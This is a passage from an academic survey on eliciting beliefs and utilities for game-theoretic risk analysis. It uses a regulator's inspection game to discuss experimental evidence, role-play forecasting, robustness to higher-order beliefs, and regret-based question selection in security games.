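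Observers did better than players under a proper scoring rule. When an observer's forecast was 10 percentage points higher, green was about 3 points more frequent. The corresponding figure was 0.3 points for players and would be 10 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The observers came from a different university and had slightly different instructions, so their role may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result gives the regulator a reason to consult an outside expert as well as the officials who deal with the firm.

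The scoring rule also affected the answers, although in theory the choice between proper rules should make no difference. Forecasts were on average 16 percentage points away from 50 per cent under the quadratic rule, but only 10 under a logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A third group had an improper rule that paid in proportion to the probability they had given to the actual choice. Their forecasts were more extreme and showed no sign of skill. When observers saw one another's forecasts, their own forecasts moved closer together but did not become significantly more accurate.

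Even one person's answers can vary. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people about the same game several times without telling them any results. The large majority gave different answers, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this. An elicitor should therefore ask for an important probability more than once.

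### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

The simulation in an adversarial risk analysis usually assumes that the firm takes the better option, given its utilities and beliefs. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, tested this assumption by measuring the same people's utilities and beliefs. In one experiment, 150 students each played five games with two strategies per player. For each outcome, such as "you get $5 and they get $10", they stated what chance of both players getting $20 would be equally good. Their answers therefore reflected any concern for the other player as well as their attitudes to risk. They also estimated the probability of each of their opponent's choices, guessed the opponent's utilities and beliefs, and judged how likely the opponent was to choose consistently with those utilities and beliefs.

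Healy then checked whether each participant's choice was a best response to their stated beliefs, given their stated utilities. The results for two of the games are in Healy's *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments*.

| Game | Choices that were best responses |
|---|---|
| Both players want the same outcome | 97% |
| One player has an obviously better choice, and the other has to rely on it (second player only) | 77% |
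| Prisoner's dilemma | 76% |
| Matching pennies, where no pair of definite choices is stable | 71% |
| Each player prefers a different equilibrium | 62% |

The first game was so easy that Healy uses it to estimate the noise in the answers, which is about 5 per cent. Matching pennies is the closest to the inspection game. The regulator modelled how the firm would predict its decision and concluded that the firm was certain to comply, so it should not inspect. But if firms depart from their best response as often as these students did, the chance of a violation is 29 per cent and the regulator should inspect.

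The departures had different causes in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets $1. Of the 45 students who cooperated, 21 did so against their stated utilities and beliefs, and 18 of these had given utilities that made defecting at least as good whatever the other player did. Healy favors the explanation that they valued the act of cooperating, apart from its results, but doubts that anyone can measure such a preference with proper incentives, because paying people for their opinion of a strategy would change the game. Similarly, someone who asks a manager only about outcomes could miss that the manager refuses on principle to break the law.

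In the last game in the table, 53 of the players in one role would have done best to accept their opponent's preferred equilibrium. Half of them thought the opponent was at least 90 per cent likely to aim for it, but 27 of the 53 still aimed for their own. Students who departed from their best response in one game were no more likely to do so in another, so an elicitor couldn't use a test game to identify students who reliably choose their best response.

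Departures were much rarer when the second player could see the first player's move. In the second game in the table, they fell from 23 per cent to 3 per cent. This is encouraging for a regulator that publishes a binding inspection rate, because the firm no longer has to guess the regulator's policy, although it still doesn't know whether an inspector will come.

Healy repeated the games with other students and left out the questions about utilities and beliefs. Play changed significantly only in the last game in the table. In one role, 93 per cent of players aimed for their preferred equilibrium with the questions and 63 per cent without them. According to Palfrey and Wang, Rutström and Wilcox also found significant effects on play, and simple statistical models in their work forecast opponents' choices better than the players did. The effect seems to depend on the game, so a regulator that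 wants to know how firms normally behave should observe some it hasn't questioned.

Inaccurate beliefs can still help predict what the person holding them will do. In *Eliciting beliefs in continuous-choice games*, Neri (2015) studied a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Neri asked traders for a few points on their probability distribution for other people's offers and fitted a curve through them. The resulting beliefs explained the traders' own offers better than either equilibrium beliefs or the actual record of offers did, though they differed from both. To predict what a firm will do, the regulator would therefore want the firm's own estimate of the inspection rate, even if it is wrong.

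### Probabilities of types

Type probabilities are easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how common each type is. In *Belief Formation in a Signaling Game without Common Prior* (Possajennikov, 2017), 216 people played 36 rounds with changing partners. In each pair, the sender had one of two types and chose one of two messages. The receiver saw the message but not the type, and chose one of two actions. Players knew how common each type was in some sessions but not in others.

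In the first round and every five rounds after that, receivers stated the probability of each type after seeing the message. They also gave a probability before seeing it if they didn't know how common the types were. Senders stated how likely the receiver was to choose each action.

Of the 56 receivers who started without knowing how common the types were, 31 put the probability at exactly 50 per cent. They then moved slowly towards the frequencies they observed. The best-fitting model resembles the counting method Banks and colleagues describe, with a starting weight of about 5 on each type. Beliefs that depended on what other players did had starting weights about half as large, so they changed faster.

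A regulator that learned this slowly could waste many inspections. Suppose one firm in ten is an opportunist and the rest are honest, but the regulator starts with a weight of 5 on each type. It would have to learn the types of about 30 firms before its estimate of the share of opportunists fell to (5 + 3)/(10 + 30), or 1/5, the level below which it should stop inspecting. Possajennikov's receivers had an advantage over a real regulator because they learned their partner's type after every round.

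Receivers chose a best response to their stated beliefs 80 per cent of the time. But participants would have earned slightly more for their forecasts by always saying 50 per cent, and about 9 per cent more by repeating the frequencies they had seen. If a regulator has usable records, counting cases in them may therefore give a better estimate of how common opportunists are than an official's impression.

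Asking for beliefs had no detectable effect on play when a quarter of senders were of the first type, and only small effects on some strategies when half or three quarters were. Play did depend on what the participants knew about the types. When a quarter of senders were of the first type, those senders chose the first message in the later rounds 20 per cent of the time if everyone knew the proportion and 63 per cent of the time if nobody did. An analyst who entered the true frequency as a common prior would therefore have mispredicted the second group, even after it had played 20 rounds.

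Most players in one set of Healy's experiments assumed that their opponent's utilities were like their own, which is another problem for type priors. The players took turns either to end the game and take the larger share of the money or to pass, which could increase the total. When asked about their opponent's utilities, selfish players guessed that their opponent was selfish in 78 per cent of cases, and altruistic players guessed that theirs was altruistic in 67 per cent. An official who would obey the rules without being inspected may similarly overestimate how many firms are honest.

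The share of each type also depended on the payoffs. When passing cost a player $1 and gave the opponent $6, players preferred to pass whatever the opponent did next in 44 per cent of the situations Healy examined. When passing cost $2 and gave the opponent only $3, the figure was 9 per cent. A firm that complies when a violation would earn it little may act as an opportunist when the gain is larger. If the gain from violating rises, the regulator has to ask about types again.

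### Forecasting real conflicts

Laboratory games have simple rules and small stakes. By contrast, Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used descriptions of six real disputes and asked people to choose the actual decision from a list. Some relied on unaided judgement, 21 were game theorists, and the rest, mostly students, acted out the disputes. Each role-player read a description of one role, then met and negotiated with the other players in their group. Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

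| Percentage of forecasts that were correct | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Proposal to share a distribution channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on one product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
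| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from the drug company case. Without it, their forecasts averaged 28 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 per cent for unaided judgement, 28 per cent for random choice and 61 per cent for role-play. In the drug company case, the board decided among themselves and no consumers took part, so there was little strategic interaction to predict.

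Green tested what game theorists do with a practical forecasting problem, not how well a carefully specified game forecasts. Nobody had elicited the parties' utilities for the game theorists, and four of those who declined to take part said they had too little information. Students rated the game theorists' explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. The participants were also a small, self-selected part of the 558 people Green approached. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a game would forecast if someone had supplied its inputs properly.

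J. Scott Armstrong's earlier experiments had supplied most of the role-play results. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, he argued that the design had favoured the game theorists and that their gain over unaided judgement might not be real. Green replied to several commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of their concerns undermined the conclusion that role-play was the best of the three methods.

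Another possible criticism was that Green had chosen disputes that didn't suit game theory. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), Green added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. Across these three and five of the original conflicts, game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, unaided students 32 per cent and role-players 62 per cent.

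These results support part of the case for relying on one party's judgements. Kadane and Larkey wanted the regulator to treat the firm's rationality as an empirical question, and Healy's students often acted against their own stated utilities and beliefs. But Kadane and Larkey's approach needs a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate enough to act on, and an official who states a probability after reading the firm's file may do little better than chance. The regulator could instead have several groups role-play the firm's managers and the regulator's inspectors, and count how often the simulated firm breaks the rules. The players then form expectations about inspections themselves, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many steps ahead the firm thinks.

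Decision makers may find the results of role-playing hard to accept. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of competing generators before a new market opened. The executives ignored the players' behaviour because it was so different from what they had expected. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

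Green measured how often role-play picked the right decision, but did not test whether the share of groups reaching a decision is a good estimate of its probability. That share is also imprecise when there are only a few groups. If 4 out of 10 groups playing the firm violate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, which includes the regulator's threshold of 20 per cent. Gomez and colleagues recommend comparing their method with role-play. This would show whether an analyst learns more by asking about an opponent's utilities and beliefs or by having people act as the opponent.

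## How much do errors in the inputs change the answer?

An error in an input matters only if it changes what the regulator should do, and then only by how much worse the wrong choice is. If four of ten role-playing groups violate, the sample is too small to show whether the regulator should inspect when its threshold is 20 per cent, but it would be large enough if the threshold were 5 per cent.

### Uneven effects in the inspection game

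The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. It gives the equilibrium inspection rate when neither side sees the other's choice, and the best binding rate when the firm sees the rate before it acts.

| Input | Change | Neither side sees the other's choice | Binding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's utility for complying | 0.67 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Chance that an inspection finds a violation | 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
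| Regulator's loss from an undetected violation | 10 to 12 | Stays at 1/3 | Stays at 1/3 |
| Probability of an opportunist | 0.25 to 0.9 | Stays at 1/3 | Stays at 1/3 |
| Probability of an opportunist | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 1/3 | Stays at 1/3 |
| Probability of an opportunist | 0.02 to 0.05 | Stays at 0 | 0 to 1/3 |

An error of 0.1 in the firm's answer to the standard gamble moves the inspection rate by 0.1, because the rate is 1 minus the firm's utility for complying. Errors of this size are common. For example, Wakker and Deneffe's two methods gave average utilities for years of life that differed by 0.13 to 0.29.

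The probability of an opportunist matters only near a threshold, which is 1/5 if neither side sees the other's choice and 1/30 if the regulator can commit to a rate. The elicitor must therefore establish who sees what before she can tell which probabilities need careful estimates.

Changing one input at a time can miss a combination that matters. The regulator's own payoffs determine the threshold of 1/5. If a visit costs 2 instead of 1, inspecting a compliant firm loses 2 and inspecting a violator saves 3, so the threshold rises to 2/5. The inspection rate then stays at 1/3 if the probability of an opportunist is 0.9, but drops to zero if that probability is 0.25.

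The size of a change in the advice is also a poor guide to how much an error lowers the payoff. Suppose the regulator thinks the probability of an opportunist is 0.15 when it is really 0.25, and so sends no inspector, which the opportunists know. The regulator gets −2.5 instead of −2. The loss is small because the two policies are almost equally good near the threshold. If the true probability is 0.9, the same estimate gives the regulator −9 instead of −2.

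With a binding rate, the direction of the error matters most. Setting the rate 0.1 higher than necessary lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.1, while setting it 0.1 too low lets the firm violate every time and lowers the payoff by about 8.7. If the elicitor's figure could be wrong by up to 0.1 either way, the regulator should add the whole 0.1 to its rate. But if the firm can't observe the rate and goes on violating a fifth of the time, the regulator's payoff is −2 whatever rate it chooses, so the error has no effect on it.

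### Small doubts about what others know

In the earlier version of Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, the project was as likely to be bad as good and half of all messages got lost. Much smaller doubts have the same effect. For example, with the same payoffs (2/5 each for joining a good project together, and 1 less for joining alone), the project might be bad only 1 per cent of the time and each message might have a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. The computers would then exchange a hundred messages on average when the project is good.

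If player 2 receives no message, either the project is bad or the message was lost, and these two rare events are almost equally probable. Joining would bring −7/5 in the first case and at most 2/5 in the second, so player 2 stays out. If player 1 receives no confirmation, player 1 puts the chance that the original message was lost at 0.5025, so joining pays at most 2/5 − 0.5025, which is negative. The rest of the argument is the same as before, and neither player joins, even though the project is good 99 per cent of the time.

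Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that the example can also give the opposite result. They go back to even odds and messages that get lost half the time, but replace the bad project with one worth 6/5, which is worth joining even alone. Player 2, without a message, now thinks there is a 2/3 chance that player 1 has seen the better project and joined, so player 2 expects at least 2/3 × 6/5 − 1/3 × 3/5, or 3/5, from joining. Player 1, without a confirmation, expects at least 2/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5, or 1/15. Everybody joins in this version. After ten messages, the players in either version know that the project is worth 2/5 and know that the other knows, but they join in this version and not in the earlier one because of a possibility that both of them have ruled out.

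Their general theorem concerns rationalisable actions, meaning those compatible with common knowledge of rationality. Both of the regulator's actions in the inspection game are rationalisable. For either one, an analyst can therefore find beliefs that are almost identical to the original ones up to any chosen level, and under which that action is the only rationalisable one.

The proof builds a chain of types. For the inspection game, the chain can start with a firm that violates whatever happens. Everyone in this table has the ordinary payoffs:

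| Type | Is certain that | Does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1 | The firm violates whatever happens | Inspects |
| Firm 2 | It faces Regulator 1 | Complies |
| Regulator 3 | It faces Firm 2 | Does not inspect |
| Firm 4 | It faces Regulator 3 | Violates |
| Regulator 5 | It faces Firm 4 | Inspects |

Regulator 3 believes that the firm has ordinary payoffs and that the firm believes the regulator does too. Its beliefs become unusual only at the third level. Regulator 5 has ordinary beliefs through four levels. If the chain continues, Regulator 101 inspects and Regulator 103 does not, even though both would give an elicitor identical answers about the first hundred levels.

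Each type's choice stays the same even if it is only 90 per cent sure of the type it faces. Firm 2, for example, still expects an inspection with a probability of at least 0.9, far above its threshold of 1/3. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that without assumptions about what is common knowledge, an analyst can safely predict only what is true of every rationalisable strategy. In the inspection game every strategy is rationalisable, so the analyst can't rule any out.

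A binding rate of 0.4 avoids the problem because a firm that sees this rate and has the ordinary payoffs does best to comply, whatever it thinks the regulator believes. The analyst can therefore leave out the higher levels of belief.

### Which changes count as small?

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris use a stricter test of closeness than Weinstein and Yildiz. They count a changed model as close to the original only if the original payoffs were very likely before anyone received any information. The e-mail game with 1 per cent doubts passes this test, but the version in which everybody joins fails because it gives the better project a prior probability of one half. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that no model that passes the test would make everybody join, but reply that the test suits cases with a real earlier stage at which everybody knew the probabilities. In many situations people simply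 start with beliefs, and a researcher can observe only the first few levels of those beliefs. A regulator that draws firms at random from a well-documented industry is closer to Kajii and Morris's case, while a regulator facing a single firm in a new industry is closer to Weinstein and Yildiz's.

Another reply is to accept strategies that are almost best responses. In the e-mail game with 1 per cent doubts, suppose player 1 joins whenever the project is good, and player 2 joins after receiving at least one message. Player 1's only mistake is to join when no confirmation comes, which happens about 2 per cent of the time and loses about 0.1 compared with staying out. Before the exchange begins, neither player could gain more than about 0.002 by changing strategy, and both expect about 0.39, nearly the full value of the project. This approximate equilibrium still exists under small doubts that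 rule out the exact one. However, it requires player 1 to join even after receiving no confirmation, when staying out would be better.

The result also depends on how the information travels. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages rarely fail. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message when the project is good, and messages get lost independently. A player who receives one expects a payoff from joining of 2/5 minus the chance that the other's message got lost, so both can join on receiving a message as long as that chance is below 2/5. To predict whether two inspection teams will act together, an elicitor may therefore learn more by asking who sends the instructions than by asking what each team thinks the other knows.

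Weinstein and Yildiz's proof also requires that, for every action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. If everybody knows that the firm loses between 4 and 12 when caught, and nothing else about the payoffs is in doubt, every firm's best choice depends on the inspection rate, so the chain in the table can't begin. But a firm that is too honest to violate can start a similar chain. A regulator who is certain of facing such a firm doesn't inspect, an ordinary firm that is certain of facing that regulator violates, and so on. The elicitor should therefore ask whether anyone involved takes seriously the possibility that a player's choice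 is fixed.

Real players may also have fewer levels of belief than the model assumes. Kets shows that standard types can produce too many equilibria for such players, because a strategy may depend on a level of belief that they don't have. The analyst then has to discard those equilibria or use types with limited depth. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, respond to Weinstein and Yildiz by arguing that several outcomes can remain possible if players may be slightly naive. On that view, asking more questions about beliefs would not necessarily narrow the prediction to one outcome.

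### The analyst's types and the players' beliefs

An analyst's list of types can differ from the players' own view of the game even if it misrepresents none of their beliefs. Kojevnikov and Song treat the list as a modelling device. In their account, players act on their actual beliefs about payoffs, about one another's beliefs, and so on, and the equilibria of the game as the players see it may differ from those of the analyst's game.

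Suppose half of all firms are opportunists, and the analyst divides the opportunists equally into large and small ones, although size affects nobody's payoffs or beliefs. Her game has an equilibrium in which large opportunists violate 4/5 of the time and small ones never do. Large opportunists are 1/4 of all firms, so the overall chance of a violation is 1/4 × 4/5, or 1/5, and the regulator is still indifferent about inspecting. But if firms act only on their payoffs and beliefs, large and small opportunists must behave alike, and each violates 2/5 of the time. That is also an equilibrium of the analyst's game, but she can't tell from her model that it is the relevant one.

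Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier showed in 2017 that the analyst's equilibria include all those of the actual game. This doesn't help if the actual game has no equilibrium, which can happen when the set of types is very large. Kojevnikov and Song prove that, for a wide class of games, the actual game has an equilibrium if the analyst's types meet their condition on beliefs, as any finite list of types does. The analyst's set of predictions may then be too large, but it includes those for the actual game. A confidence interval that is valid for her predictions is therefore valid for the actual game's predictions too, and she can calculate it without modeling infinitely many levels of belief.

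The guarantee assumes that her types reproduce the players' beliefs correctly. It doesn't help an analyst who has mistaken Regulator 3 for Regulator 5.

### Choosing the next question

These results suggest an order of work:

1. Solve the game with rough inputs, and give a range for each input that is in doubt.
2. Move the inputs across their ranges, singly and in pairs, and note where the best action changes. Do the same with any other plausible account of who sees what.
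3. At each of these thresholds, calculate what it would cost to be on the wrong side.
4. Ask next about whichever input could reduce the largest possible loss the most, and stop when that loss is tolerable.

Regret makes the last two steps precise. It is how much less a decision maker gets from an action than she could have got if she had known the true inputs. An action's maximum regret is the largest regret that the remaining ranges allow, and the minimax-regret action is the one whose maximum regret is smallest. *RIGA* (2023) describes a method in which the analyst asks one question at a time until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the result is the option the person actually prefers.

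Suppose the regulator can bind itself to a rate and knows only that the firm loses between 4 and 12 when caught. A rate of 1/2 deters any such firm, if an indifferent firm complies. The most the regulator can regret is 1/4, because a firm that loses 12 would have complied at a rate of 1/4. Any lower rate risks a violation and a regret of more than 7, so 1/2 is the best choice. The analyst then asks an expert whether the firm's loss is more than 8:

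| Expert's answer | Remaining range for the loss | Best rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet asked | 4 to 12 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Yes | 8 to 12 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| No | 4 to 8 | 1/2 | 0.17 |

Suppose the firm might also be honest, and the probability that it is an opportunist is between 0.3 and 0.9. Asking whether that probability is above one half would leave the maximum regret at 0.25, so the analyst can skip the question. Because the maximum regret is 0.25, no study of the firm's finances can be worth more than that to this regulator.

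The calculation assumes that the expert is right. If the expert answers yes but the loss is 7, the regulator lowers its rate to 1/3, the firm violates, and the regret is about 8.3 instead of the calculated maximum of 0.08. The analyst could guard against this by treating a yes as ruling out only losses below 6. The rate would then be 0.4, the maximum regret would be 0.15, and the expert's mistake would do almost no harm.

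Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) were the first to choose questions in this way for security games, in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*. They assume the defender knows her own payoffs but has only a range for each of the attacker's. In one example, the defender can cover one of three targets, and the attacker gains between 0 and 10 from an uncovered target and loses up to 4 at a covered one. If she planned for the worst case, the defender would always cover the target where an attack hurts her most, even though covering it reduces the harm only from 7 to 6. Her maximum regret would then be 11, because the attacker might choose a target where coverage would have turned a loss of 6 into a gain of 5. Covering the three targets 34, 44 and 22 per cent of the time reduces her maximum regret to 6.2.

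For each question, an expert says whether the attacker's gain and loss at one target lie above the middle of their ranges, which gives four possible answers. The most thorough way to choose the target is to calculate, for every target, the average fall in regret over the four answers. This worked best in simulated games with five targets, but it took about 20 times as long as the other methods and was impractical with 20 targets. A shortcut is to assume that the answer will rule out the payoffs that cause the current maximum regret. With 20 targets, this reduced regret significantly faster than random questions and took only 8 per cent longer to run. With five targets, the methods differed little.

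Nguyen and colleagues report how fast regret fell but not how many questions the method saved, and a computer answered every question correctly. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) comes closest to giving a count, but for a problem without an opponent. A computer had to find the best plan for a decision maker whose preferences it did not know. Regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while much about the preferences was still uncertain. An analyst can therefore find the best action without measuring utilities precisely, but a hundred questions is too many for most interviews.

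### A check against field data

The test at Los Angeles airport varied only the probabilities of the attacker types. In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues also examined payoffs and assumptions about behaviour, using records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers had recorded 40,611 observations over a year of patrols. The researchers divided the park into 2,423 one-kilometre squares and used the number of animals in each square as its value to a poacher.

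They first tested which model of the poachers best predicted the locations of 2,352 attacks. Their score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen attacked square above a randomly chosen square that was not attacked, so guessing scores 0.5. A model of erratic poachers who weigh animals, patrols and penalties scored 0.67. Adding the distance a poacher has to travel raised the score to 0.73. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted very badly. Leaving something out of the payoffs, or assuming too much rationality, can therefore cause errors that more precise animal counts would not correct.

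The researchers then gave the animal density in each square a range of 5 or 10 units and compared the rangers' actual patrols with patrols their program designed to minimise maximum regret. In ten random sets of 50 squares, the program's patrols had significantly lower maximum regret with both ranges. The program was bound to do well on this measure because it minimises it. The comparison therefore shows how much the rangers' patrols depended on knowing where the animals were, but it doesn't show how many animals the new patrols would save.

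The same method can direct a drone instead of an interview. In simulations of a park with 25 squares, a drone could survey three neighbouring squares per flight, and each visit halved the uncertainty about that square's payoffs. Over five flights, routes through the squares that contributed most to regret reduced regret significantly more than random routes. A drone can count animals, but it can't measure how far a poacher is willing to walk or how much he fears arrest, so the rangers would still have to estimate those from past attacks or ask people who know the poachers.
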